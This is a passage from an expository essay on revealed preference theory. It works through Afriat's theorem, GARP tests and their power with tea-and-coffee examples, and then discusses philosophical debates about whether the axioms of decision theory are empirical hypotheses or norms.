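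The weak axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it allows longer cycles. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length, and showed that a consumer's demand satisfies it if and only if it is consistent with maximizing utility. His result concerned a demand function, meaning everything a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, and nobody has such a record. In 1967 Sydney Afriat became the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite record of purchases to be consistent with maximizing utility, as Polisson and Renou (2016) point out in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique (2019) credits this line of work with giving "empirical meaning to the hypothesis of rationality" in economics.

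Afriat's condition is now called the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A bundle that a consumer buys counts as at least as good as every bundle that would have cost the same or less, and as strictly better than every bundle that would have cost less. GARP rules out any chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict comparison. Unlike the strong axiom, it allows a consumer to be indifferent between two bundles that cost the same.

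Afriat's theorem, in the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove, is that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. (A concave function is one on which extra goods never add utility at an increasing rate.) Both conditions hold exactly when one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases,

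uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here pₜ·xₜ is what she spent on occasion t, and pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle from occasion s would have cost her then. We can read uₜ as the utility of what she bought and λₜ as what an extra dollar was worth to her. If the other bundle would have cost $3 more than she spent, its utility can exceed that of her bundle by at most what those $3 were worth to her. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist. If they do, they yield a utility function that fits her purchases, though many other functions will usually fit too.

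The theorem also shows which assumptions can be tested. Assuming continuity and concavity rules out no further records, because any record that fits a preference for more over less also fits a continuous and concave utility function. The preference for more is essential to the test. Without it, Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function would fit every possible record, since a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

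Not all historians of economics see this as steady progress. Wong's *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* disputes both that the programme was ever completed and that Samuelson's contributions to it are consistent with one another. Wanting to do without utility, as Samuelson did in 1938, is certainly in tension with proving that the axioms are equivalent to maximizing it. But anyone testing whether people maximize utility needs that equivalence, because it guarantees that purchases can refute the hypothesis only by violating the axioms.

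### A buyer who fails

Suppose tea costs $2 a packet and coffee $1. A woman spends $10 on four packets of tea and two of coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on two packets of tea and four of coffee. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8.

In the first week she could have bought the second basket and had $2 left for more tea or coffee. If she prefers more to less, she must prefer the first basket to the second. The same reasoning about the second week implies that she prefers the second basket to the first. So no stable utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same conclusion. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

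She could easily have passed by buying two packets of tea and six of coffee in the first week, and six of tea and two of coffee in the second. Each basket would have cost $14 at the other week's prices, so neither purchase would have revealed a preference between the two baskets, and a utility function would have fitted both purchases.

In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. For a given fraction e, a purchase counts in favor of the chosen bundle over another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the buyer spent, which is her adjusted budget. The comparison is strict only if the other bundle would have cost less than that. A lower e leaves fewer comparisons, and Afriat's efficiency index is the highest e at which the record satisfies GARP. For the tea buyer it is 0.8. At any higher value, $8 is less than the adjusted budget, so both strict comparisons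 remain and the record still fails. At 0.8 the adjusted budget is exactly $8, so neither comparison is strict and she may be indifferent between the baskets.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the index as a measure of waste, meaning money the consumer spends beyond what she needs to reach a given level of utility. Suppose that the utility of T packets of tea and C of coffee is the smaller of 2T + C and T + 2C. Both of her baskets then have a utility of 8, which she could have reached in either week for $8. She wasted a fifth of her money each week, and no utility function that rises with quantity brings the waste below a fifth in both weeks.

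Houtman and Maks (1985) proposed finding the largest consistent part of the record. Here that is one of the two purchases, and it could be either one. Both measures show how far her choices are from consistency. Nishimura's transitive core always returns a consistent order, which it does by leaving out comparisons. When someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, it ranks none of the three above another.

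According to Dziewulski and colleagues, purchase data very often violate GARP in empirical studies, and Afriat's index is arguably the most common measure of the violation. A researcher who uses the index to decide whether people are "rational enough" has to choose a pass mark before seeing the scores. Every record passes if the mark is low enough, so a researcher who can lower it afterwards is again assuming rationality instead of testing it.

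### How much a pass is worth

Now suppose prices stay the same but the woman's budget rises from $10 in the first week to $20 in the second. If she spends all of it, her second basket costs $20, which she could not have afforded in the first week. The only comparison her record can contain favours the second basket, so it cannot contain a cycle. She could buy nothing but tea one week and nothing but coffee the next and still pass. Like the two choices in the report's first example, these purchases don't test anything. Real household records come close to this case when incomes rise and relative prices hardly move.

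The power of a test is the probability that someone who does not fit the hypothesis will fail the test. To calculate it, we have to say how she chooses instead. Suppose in the original example she spends all her money each week but divides it between tea and coffee at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. In the first week she buys between zero and five packets of tea (allowing fractions). Her basket will be affordable the following week only if it contains at least 3⅓ packets of tea, which happens one time in three. Similarly, her second basket would have been affordable in the first week only if it contains at least 3⅓ packets of coffee, which also happens one time in three. She fails only if both happen, so the power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

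Passing such a test multiplies the odds that she is maximizing utility rather than buying at random by only 9/8. More purchases make the test much more informative. A random buyer who faces each of the two budgets five times will fail about 75 percent of the time. One who faces each budget ten times will fail about 97 percent of the time, so passing that test multiplies the odds by about 29.

The budgets also limit how low anyone can score on Afriat's index. When the prices are $1.10 and $1 and swap between the weeks, the random buyer fails more often than at $2 and $1, about 23 percent of the time with two purchases. But her index can't fall below 0.91, whereas it can fall to 0.5 at $2 and $1. An index of 0.95 is therefore much less impressive at the closer prices, and researchers who report the index should also report how random buyers would score on the same budgets.

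A test with high power against random buyers may have low power against other buyers. A woman who spends half her money on tea and half on coffee out of habit will pass every time, like the person who always took the first option alphabetically. Her purchases maximize the product of the two quantities.

### When transitivity is what the test tests

The tea buyer's two purchases contradict each other directly, so her failure did not involve transitivity. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, identifies when transitivity adds anything testable beyond consistency between each pair of purchases. It never does with only two goods and ordinary prices, because, as Rose proved in 1958, purchases that satisfy the weak axiom then always satisfy the strong axiom too. An experiment in which people divide a budget between two goods can therefore show that they are inconsistent,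 but it cannot find anyone whose purchases are consistent in every pair but intransitive overall.

With three goods, it can. Suppose a woman has $6 a week to spend on fruit, at these prices per bag:

| Week | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | 3 bags of apples |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | 3 bags of bananas |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | 3 bags of cherries |

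In the first week, three bags of bananas would have cost her $3 and three bags of cherries $9. Her purchase reveals that she prefers the apples to the bananas, but reveals nothing about the cherries. Her second purchase reveals that she prefers the bananas to the cherries, and her third that she prefers the cherries to the apples. No two of the purchases conflict, but the three together form a cycle.

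Cherchye and colleagues found a condition on budgets that determines whether such a case is possible. The condition compares each week's prices after dividing them by what the consumer spent that week. Transitivity adds nothing if, in every set of three weeks, some weighted average of two weeks' adjusted prices is at least as high as the third week's for every good, or at least as low for every good. If any three weeks violate this condition, some possible purchases in those weeks would satisfy the weak axiom but violate the strong one.

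A simple case shows why. Suppose she spends the same amount each week, and the prices in week 1 are halfway between those in weeks 2 and 3. Suppose also that her purchases form a cycle in which basket 1 beats basket 2, basket 2 beats basket 3, and basket 3 beats basket 1. Since basket 2 beats basket 3, she could have afforded basket 3 in week 2, and she bought it in week 3. She could therefore also have afforded it in week 1, when prices were the average of the other two weeks' prices. So basket 1 beats basket 3 and basket 3 beats basket 1, which means the purchases from weeks 1 and 3 are enough to show that her choices are inconsistent.

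The condition does not depend on what she buys, so an experimenter can use it to choose prices that test transitivity. An economist who cannot choose the prices can use it to check whether any purchases at those prices could have violated transitivity.

Experiments that offer only pairs of options can also miss inconsistencies that appear in choices from longer lists. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, separates two things that the weak axiom guarantees when we know what someone would choose from every list. Her choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, and that ranking explains what she chooses from longer lists. In one of his examples, a shopper chooses apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, is happy with either bananas or kiwis, and chooses either of those over dates. Her choices between pairs are transitive, with dates at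 the bottom, yet when she can have any of the four, she is willing to take apples or dates.

Intransitive preferences can still explain choices among more than two options, provided they don't form a cycle of strict preferences, which would leave the person with no best option. For example, a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Brussels but is indifferent between Brussels and Korea, and between Amsterdam and Korea. This violates transitivity, which would require her to prefer Amsterdam to Korea. Yet offered all three, she is willing to go to Amsterdam or Korea, because she prefers no other option to either.

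### Testing beliefs and other axioms

The same approach extends to other axioms. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) gives a general test for a large family of them, including independence. The paper uses stationarity to illustrate the difficulty. Under this axiom, if two plans start with the same item, removing it and moving everything else up a day does not change the preference between them.

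Suppose someone eats one fruit a day, and x and y are two plans for tomorrow onwards. She prefers an apple followed by x to a banana followed by y, and a banana followed by x to an apple followed by y. She also prefers cherries followed by y to a dragonfruit followed by x, and a dragonfruit followed by y to cherries followed by x. These four choices contain no cycle, so transitive preferences can produce them, but not if those preferences are also stationary. If y is at least as good as x, stationarity implies that any fruit followed by y is at least as good as the same fruit followed by x. Her preferences then form a cycle: an apple followed by x beats a banana followed by y, which is at least as good as a banana followed by x, which beats an apple followed by y, which is at least as good as an apple followed by x. If x is at least as good as y, the choices that involve cherries and dragonfruit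 form a cycle in the same way.

Even if the observer never offered her a choice between x and y, he can try every possible preference between them and find that none fits both the axioms and her observed choices. When some preferences do fit, Caradonna and Chambers can also identify the unobserved comparisons on which all such preferences agree. The axioms entitle him to infer only those comparisons.

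Stronger assumptions can make even a single purchase informative. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads costs $2, and one that pays $1 if it lands tails costs $1. A woman spends $2 on a single heads ticket, when she could have bought two tails tickets for the same money. One purchase can never violate GARP, so some utility function over tickets fits her choice. But if she thinks the coin is fair and cares only about how much she wins, she has turned down a better bet. She might think that heads is much more likely, but the test assumes, as Mosteller and Nogee did, that she accepts the stated odds.

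### Three answers to measure, a fourth to test

Ramsey's method of measuring utility by midpoints shows how to count the surplus that makes a model overidentified. Suppose a subject values any even-odds gamble at the worse prize plus 0.42 of the gap between the prizes. The experimenter, who doesn't know this, gives $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, and asks her what sum for certain would be exactly as good as each gamble.

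| Even-odds gamble | Her answer | Utility the experimenter gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $42 | ½ |
| $0 or $42 | $17.64 | ¼ |
| $42 or $100 | $66.36 | ¾ |

Expected utility theory fits these answers perfectly, but it would have fitted any others between the two prizes, because each answer introduces a sum of money whose utility he did not know. He has three equations and three unknowns. She actually values every dollar equally and gives less weight to the better prize, but he might conclude that she maximizes expected utility and that extra dollars are worth less to her as she gets richer.

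His fourth question is about an even-odds gamble between $17.64 and $66.36. As in the earlier example with $150 and $650, its expected utility is ½, so she should answer $42 again. But by her rule she answers 17.64 + 0.42 × 48.72, or $38.10. The theory then implies that $38.10 and $42 are equally good, so no utility function that rises with money can fit all four answers. The experimenter used the first three answers to measure her utilities, so only the fourth tests whether she has the kind of preferences he assumed.

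If her rule used some other weight w in place of 0.42, her fourth answer would fall short of the predicted one by

$100 × w(1 − w)(1 − 2w),

with a negative value meaning that she overshoots. For weights between 0 and 1, this is zero only when w is ½, so the question would catch everyone who follows such a rule and weights the prizes unequally. But the gap is never as large as $10, and for this subject it is $3.90. If her answers vary by a few dollars from day to day, the experimenter will have to ask her many times. Her failure also has nothing to do with transitivity. She puts a dollar value on every gamble and prefers the one with the higher value, so her preferences are complete and transitive, and it is independence that she violates.

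Whether the fourth answer is a surplus depends on what else the experimenter is willing to adjust. Suppose the better prize always depended on rain, and he had assumed that she gave rain a probability of ½. He could then explain all four answers by saying that she gives rain a probability of 0.42 and values money in proportion to the amount. To rule this out, he has to repeat the questions with the better prize depending on no rain. If her answers are the same, this explanation would require her to give rain and no rain a probability of 0.42 each, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. Ramsey's first step, finding an event that she treats as having even odds, includes this check.

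### What the tests take for granted

Testing a woman's purchases against GARP assumes that they all come from one set of tastes. The tea buyer might have stopped liking tea between the two weeks. But a single purchase can't violate GARP, so if her tastes could change between purchases, every record would pass.

The economist also has to identify her options correctly. He assumes that four packets of tea and two of coffee are the same option in both weeks, which may be wrong if she had guests in the second. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, observe that no situation ever repeats exactly, so if every difference mattered, nobody could learn anything from one choice about the next. The economist has to treat some differences as irrelevant, and he can't tell which from the purchases alone.

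Finally, he assumes that her purchases reveal her preferences. If she misread a price or bought the coffee for a neighbour, her purchases might fail the test even though her preferences satisfy the axioms.

These are substantial assumptions, but they do not make the test circular. An economist can assume that the woman's tastes are stable, that he has described the baskets correctly and that she bought what she preferred, without knowing whether her purchases will satisfy GARP. If they violate it, either her preferences are inconsistent or one of the other assumptions is false, and he cannot tell which from the violation alone. Physicists often face the same problem when an experiment goes wrong, as Suppes pointed out to Davidson, and they deal with it by testing the other assumptions separately.

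### Robinson's charge and Sen's

The economist Joan Robinson accused the theory of circularity in *Economic Philosophy* (1962). She complained that utility is supposed to be the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, yet the only evidence for this quality is that people want to buy them. She also denied that purchases could reveal preferences. An economist can observe a person's response to two sets of prices only at two different times, and can't tell how much of the difference is due to the prices and how much to a change in the person's tastes.

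The complaint is fair when someone uses utility to explain a single purchase. Dekel and Lipman give a similar example of a bad explanation, that a man bought insurance because he just likes buying insurance. They argue that it is better to say he dislikes risk, because this also predicts other things he does, such as how he invests. Those predictions could be wrong, so the explanation isn't circular. Afriat's theorem makes utility in general testable in a similar way, by identifying the combinations of purchases that no stable and increasing utility function could explain, though it can't explain why the woman bought tea.

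Robinson's point about time is harder to answer, because the theory alone provides no way to tell a change of taste from an inconsistency. But an experimenter can alternate between the first week's prices and the second week's. If the woman keeps switching between the same two baskets as the prices change, changing tastes can explain her choices only if her tastes change back and forth with the prices. That could happen if, for instance, she judges the quality of tea by its price, but the experimenter could test this by hiding the prices of individual packets.

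In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen argued that the theory is empty as an account of what motivates people. If we define a person's preferences as whatever she chooses, and her utility as a number that represents those preferences, then she can hardly avoid maximizing her own utility, whether she is an egoist or devotes her life to others. The only exception Sen allowed was that she might choose inconsistently.

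That exception is enough for tests like GARP. Sen's argument doesn't undermine them as tests of whether choices fit a pattern, and Sen is right that passing implies little else. A woman whose purchases satisfy GARP may be selfish or generous, and may be acting on habit rather than judgement. An economist who uses preferences only to represent choices can accept this, since he never claimed more. A philosopher who takes preferences to be judgements can treat the result as evidence about the woman's preferences only if she chose in accordance with them.

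The theory could still be empty in practice if economists never let a failure count against it, and many do keep using utility maximization despite the purchase records that violate GARP. Dekel and Lipman defend its continued use. They argue that almost every model is false if taken strictly, and that a false prediction need not discredit a model unless the simplification behind it is also crucial to what the model is meant to explain. This is a good reason to keep using utility maximization to predict how a tax on tea will affect sales. It does not help defend the claim that shoppers have consistent preferences, because inconsistent purchases directly contradict that claim.

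## The view that the axioms are standards for judging preferences

Someone who takes the axioms as standards would say that the tea buyer's purchases count against her rather than the theory. Buchak compares decision theory with logic. A man who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut has made a mistake, but his mistake is no evidence against logic. Logic requires only that his beliefs be consistent, and on this view decision theory likewise requires only that the tea buyer's preferences be consistent.

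To criticize her in this way, we need to know what she prefers, and it has to be possible for her preferences to violate the axioms.

### Preferences as states of mind

Both conditions are easier to meet if preferences are states of mind that people's choices express, sometimes badly. This view is called mentalism. Its rival, behaviourism, holds that preferences are just patterns in choices. Wedgwood notes in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a mentalist, takes preferences to be "total subjective comparative evaluations", which combine with beliefs to determine what people choose. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also regard as real although nobody observes them directly.

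A mentalist can use a person's choices as evidence of what she prefers, along with what she says, the reasons she gives, what she considers before choosing, and how she feels about what she gets. If the woman who took C over A is dismayed when she opens the box and says she misread the label, she probably preferred A. If she can explain at length what she likes about C, she probably preferred C.

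These kinds of evidence can also point to different states of mind. Wedgwood distinguishes liking one thing more than another, choosing it, and judging it better. A man whose doctor has forbidden cream may like his coffee better with cream but choose to drink it black. Wedgwood complains that Hausman never makes clear how his "evaluations" differ from judgements of value. Transitivity is a more plausible standard for some of these states than for others. It would be odd to judge A better than B and B better than C, but deny that A is better than C. It is less obvious what is wrong with liking A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, since how much we enjoy something can depend on what we compare it with.

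### The case for behaviourism

Critics of behaviourism often argue that economists have to appeal to mental states because they can't interpret a choice without knowing what the person believes. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) replies that this establishes only a limited mentalism about the options. For example, if a woman believes that a lottery is rigged, an economist may have to take this into account when he describes her options. But he can then still treat her preferences as patterns in what she chooses.

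Another common objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if having the preference just means making the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that this objection relies on the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, an explanation brings many facts under one pattern. For example, a single ranking of ten options accounts for the choices between all 45 pairs.

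Behaviourism may therefore be good enough for describing and predicting choices, but it is less suited to criticizing them. A behaviourist can point out that a woman's choices form a cycle, but he has to explain why that is a fault. Wedgwood regards irrationality as a defect of thought, and her choices alone show only that she acts as if she had certain thoughts. If she took C because her hand slipped, her choices form a cycle but there is nothing wrong with her thinking.

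### What the representation theorems leave open

The representation theorems connect preferences with beliefs and utilities, but they may not bridge this gap. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what they should be like. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can neither define beliefs and desires nor justify the norms of expected utility theory.

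Both arguments start from the difference between maximizing utility and being representable as maximizing it. Consider these two descriptions of the same person:

- She always takes the option that comes first alphabetically.
- If A has a utility of 3, B of 2 and C of 1, she always takes the option with the highest utility.

Both are true, but she has never considered how much she wants anything. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

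The same gap affects beliefs. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Anyone who applied the theorem to his preferences would attribute his old beliefs and desires to him. The objection that nobody could have such a mind is a further claim about how minds work, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

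Meacham and Weisberg argue that this further claim must be either an empirical hypothesis or a definition, and that it fails as either. The hypothesis would be that people really have the beliefs and utilities that the theorem yields. But people often violate the axioms, and their preferences depend on more than what they believe and want. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. Many would also drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could make the weaker claim that people would have these beliefs and utilities if their preferences satisfied the axioms. This is hard to refute, but only because we have no evidence about such people.

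Alternatively, one could define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem derives from a person's preferences. People who violate the axioms would then have neither. Anyone who has both would maximize expected utility by definition, so there would be no point in telling anyone to maximize it.

The attempt to justify the norms has a similar problem. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences do can be represented as maximizing expected utility, so we ought to maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this is invalid. Suppose that drinking a glass of old malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences match those of a possible puritan who does maximize expected utility. Jones's preferences therefore satisfy the axioms, which is all the argument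 requires of him, even though he acts against his own desires.

A defender of the argument could weaken its conclusion to say that we ought to act as if we maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem is then irrelevant, because the argument already assumes that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. This is slightly unfair, since the theorem may show people what accepting the axioms commits them to, though it gives them no additional reason to accept the axioms.

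### The same choices with different beliefs

In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that the preferences of someone who maximizes expected utility can also be represented in other ways. For example, Anne believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't, and she values bets at their expected utility. Ben believes to degree 0.36 that it will rain and 0.16 that it won't, but he weights each utility by the square root of his degree of belief. These square roots are 0.6 and 0.4, so if Anne and Ben assign the same utilities to outcomes, they will rank all bets on rain the same way.

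Ben's degrees of belief add up to only 0.52, so they are not probabilities. If his degree of belief in every event is the square of Anne's, no choice between bets will distinguish him from her.

The example is also a problem for the philosopher David Christensen's attempt to use the theorems to show that degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. He added the norm that someone who is more confident of one event than another ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the first. But Anne and Ben both satisfy this norm, because they rank events in the same order of likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg describe an even stranger scale that also preserves the order, with −1 for an impossible event, 0 for an even chance and infinity for a certainty.

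Zynda proposes that Anne and Ben have the same beliefs, described on different scales, and that only what all the representations share is real, such as both thinking rain more likely than no rain. The draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two representations are just different ways of saying the same thing. Meacham and Weisberg object that if only the order is real, we can't say that Anne thinks rain much more likely than snow, or that she is more confident of rain than someone else. Yet such differences seem to affect what people assert and how they respond to evidence.

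If Anne and Ben really differ, an observer can't find the difference only by watching them bet. He could ask each of them how likely rain is, but he would also have to know how they use numbers.

### A norm that nobody can violate

Suppose an interpreter only ever ascribes transitive preferences. A woman chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and he concludes that one of the choices was a slip. If she insists that she meant all three, he concludes that she changed her mind or misunderstood the question. Whatever she does or says, he will never find her preferences intransitive. If he then tells her that preferences ought to be transitive, he is not criticizing hers or anyone else's. As Buchak says of expected utility theory in general, a norm that was impossible to violate "would lose its bite".

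He could still criticize her for failing to choose what she prefers. But that is a different norm, and someone with transitive preferences can violate it by choosing carelessly.

A norm that nobody can satisfy is also a problem, and Wedgwood thinks completeness is such a norm in the form that the representation theorems need. The theorems apply to infinitely many options, so a person would need infinitely many preferences to satisfy completeness. Wedgwood doubts that beings with finite minds could have so many, and rationality can't require the impossible. Some decision theorists therefore require only that a person's preferences could be extended to a complete set without becoming incoherent. Transitivity doesn't have this problem, since a person can check her preferences among the handful of options in front of her, but it is still a question whether she can violate it.

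### Assuming only general coherence

Davidson's weaker claim, that people's attitudes must be coherent on the whole, allows a person to violate the axioms in some of her preferences. An interpreter can find that most of her preferences form a ranking but three of them form a cycle, and criticize her for the cycle. Buchak's interpreters also assume that people conform to the axioms only roughly, and she explains how people can fall short. She holds that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and people can aim at something without achieving it.

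But Buchak concedes that her method of inferring beliefs and desires from the closest consistent set of preferences doesn't allow for inconsistent beliefs or desires, only for preferences that sometimes fail to match them. An interpreter who uses it can say that the runner who sleeps through her alarm has failed to act on her desire to exercise, but not that her desires conflict.

So this reply fails if the interpreter assumes coherence overall but then dismisses every exception as a lapse. We can test whether he does this by asking what a person would have to do or say for him to ascribe cyclic preferences to her. If he can't describe anything, he is assuming transitivity in every case.

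It also fails if violations are too common to be exceptions. Meacham and Weisberg argue that rivals such as cumulative prospect theory describe choices at the same level of abstraction as expected utility theory and predict them better, so expected utility theory is not even the best approximation to how people choose. If preferences that violate independence fit a person's choices and what she says about them better than any that satisfy it, an interpreter has no good reason to ascribe preferences that satisfy it. Buchak suggests that people may still be aiming at the correct norm of rationality, and that this norm may not be expected utility. Interpretation could then still assume rationality, but independence would have to be given up as the standard.

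Even if the reply succeeds, it has the odd consequence that someone can be criticized for her preferences if her attitudes are a little incoherent, but not if they are completely incoherent, because then she has no preferences.

### Using different axioms for interpretation and criticism

The interpreter could instead use some axioms to work out what people prefer and others to judge those preferences. In Allais's problem, he can assume that people prefer the lotteries they choose and then use independence to judge whether their preferences are consistent. This isn't circular, because his assumptions don't imply independence. The subject in the earlier example who put a weight of 0.42 on the better prize had complete and transitive preferences over gambles but still violated independence.

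Wedgwood gives a deliberately silly definition of preference to show how this approach can go wrong. Suppose preferring A to B just means expecting more money from A. Preferences must then be transitive, because amounts of money are. An economist who asks people what they would pay for each option, and ranks the options by price, will also never find a cycle. Finding inconsistencies requires other evidence, such as people's choices between pairs of options. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gathered such evidence in the 1970s and found that many people chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Meacham and Weisberg cite this as evidence that people habitually violate transitivity.

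Savage and Christensen disagree about whether to interpret people by assuming that they bet according to their confidence. Savage defined being more confident of rain than of snow as preferring to stake a prize on rain, so nobody can be more confident of rain and yet prefer to bet on snow. For Christensen, betting according to one's confidence is a norm, which people can violate. But an interpreter who agrees with Christensen needs some way to discover how confident people are without assuming that they follow this norm.

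A critic can show that a particular division fails by deriving the axiom used for criticism from the principles used for interpretation, or by showing that the interpreter needs that axiom to work out the preferences he wants to judge. For instance, anyone who uses Ramsey's method relies on independence to measure utilities, so he is entitled to criticize people for violating it only on the basis of their answers to surplus questions, such as the fourth one about gambles.

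### Settling the preferences first

The most direct reply is to establish a person's preferences using evidence that doesn't depend on the axiom. Buchak adapts an example of Savage's in which a man will add $200 to the price of a new car to get a radio, but would not pay $200 to have one fitted if the car came without one. The axioms require him to change one of these preferences but don't determine which. If other evidence shows that he would rather have $200 than a radio, then refusing the radio with the new car would bring his choice into line with his desires, while agreeing to have one fitted later would mean changing his desires.

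What people say about their preferences helps to test the axiom, because it could conflict with the interpreter's first conclusions. This is true even if, as a behaviourist might object, what they say is just more behaviour.

A more serious worry is that interpreting what people say already involves assuming they are rational. But as with choices, it may be enough to assume they are generally coherent. Suppose a woman describes her tastes clearly, answers questions about them sensibly, and says she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the interpreter refuses to take her at her word only because these preferences form a cycle, he is not using her words as independent evidence.

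A person's choices and her words can also give conflicting evidence of what she prefers. One proposal, which Buchak (2009) discusses in her review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, is to count something as a person's "considered preference" only when her choice and her words agree. Bermúdez objects that this leads to a regress, because when they disagree, the person has to decide which to endorse, and for that she already needs considered preferences about which to endorse. An outside observer can avoid this decision by recording no preference. But some apparent cycles will then disappear because one of the three preferences is missing, and this shouldn't count as evidence that the person's preferences are transitive.

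We could test this reply by having the interpreter decide how much weight to give words, feelings and choices before he knows whether they form a cycle. He could set these weights using pairs of options that can't form a cycle, for instance by checking whether people's words or their first choices better predict what they are glad to have. He should then apply the same weights to sets of three options. The reply fails if he can keep everyone's preferences transitive only by changing the weights when a cycle appears, or if the evidence is too mixed to show what people prefer.

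### Savage and the Allais problem

Even if an interpreter can identify preferences that violate an axiom, that doesn't show that the axiom is wrong, just as the mistakes people often make in arithmetic don't show that arithmetic is false. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) rejects transitivity as a general norm but agrees that it was never an empirical claim about what people's preferences are like.

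Savage himself had the combination of preferences that independence rules out when he first considered Allais's problem. As he recounts in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he still felt its attraction afterwards. He then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With the sums from the earlier version of the problem, the options are:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
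|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, lottery | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, 11 percent chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, 10 percent chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes, so he ignored them. For the remaining tickets, the two choices offer identical options. Savage found he preferred the safer option in both, reversed his original preference in the second choice, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

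He did not claim that he had never had the original preference, or that he had misread the options. Either claim would have meant that there was no error in his preferences to correct. His response therefore shows how an axiom can serve as a standard, but it relies on his knowing what he preferred before he applied the standard.

It is weaker evidence that independence is the right standard. The table persuades only someone willing to ignore the last column. A person who values the certainty of the first option can reply that this certainty depends on all 100 tickets, so she loses sight of it when she considers them separately. Savage also had an interest in keeping his own axiom. When Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects arguments on both sides in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), most of those who had violated independence continued to do so.

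Such persistence is relevant to whether the axiom is a good standard, though it doesn't refute it. Meacham and Weisberg suggest that we should defend norms of choice as we defend norms in ethics, by weighing their advantages and disadvantages and asking how well they fit our considered judgements about cases. If so, the judgements of people who understand an axiom and reject it are part of the evidence. Buchak suggests that people's choices might matter for another reason. Human behaviour is generally quite successful, so if it diverges wildly from expected utility theory, we have reason to reconsider whether the theory is the right norm.

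Baumann's own argument against transitivity relies on a judgement of this kind. Fred is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann assigns a value of 0.3 to the improvement in the meal at each step up and a loss of only 0.001 to spending the extra $2, which gives a net gain of 0.299. Going back from the saltimbocca to the pizza makes the meal worse by 0.6, but saving $4 is worth 0.799, which gives a net gain of 0.199.

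Baumann concludes that Fred is not irrational. Each preference makes sense, and objecting merely that they are intransitive would beg the question. But a critic could instead object that Fred treats two $2 increases as negligible when he considers them one at a time and as important when he considers them together. If he dropped one of his preferences on noticing this, as Savage did, that would be some evidence for transitivity as a norm, while if he understood the criticism and still saw nothing to correct, that would be some evidence against it.

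To use such evidence, a researcher has to decide whose judgements count as considered without checking whether those judgements agree with the axiom. He might require that subjects can explain the options and the arguments on both sides in their own words. If he also treats continued rejection of the axiom as a sign that a subject hasn't understood it, every judgement he counts as considered will support the axiom, whatever the subjects think.

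## Whether redescribing the options can rescue any axiom

Savage's table describes the outcomes of the Allais lotteries only as sums of money. If getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a different outcome from getting nothing otherwise, someone's original choices don't violate independence and they have no error to correct. An observer therefore has to decide which options count as the same before he can say whether choices violate an axiom.

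### Missing a sure $400

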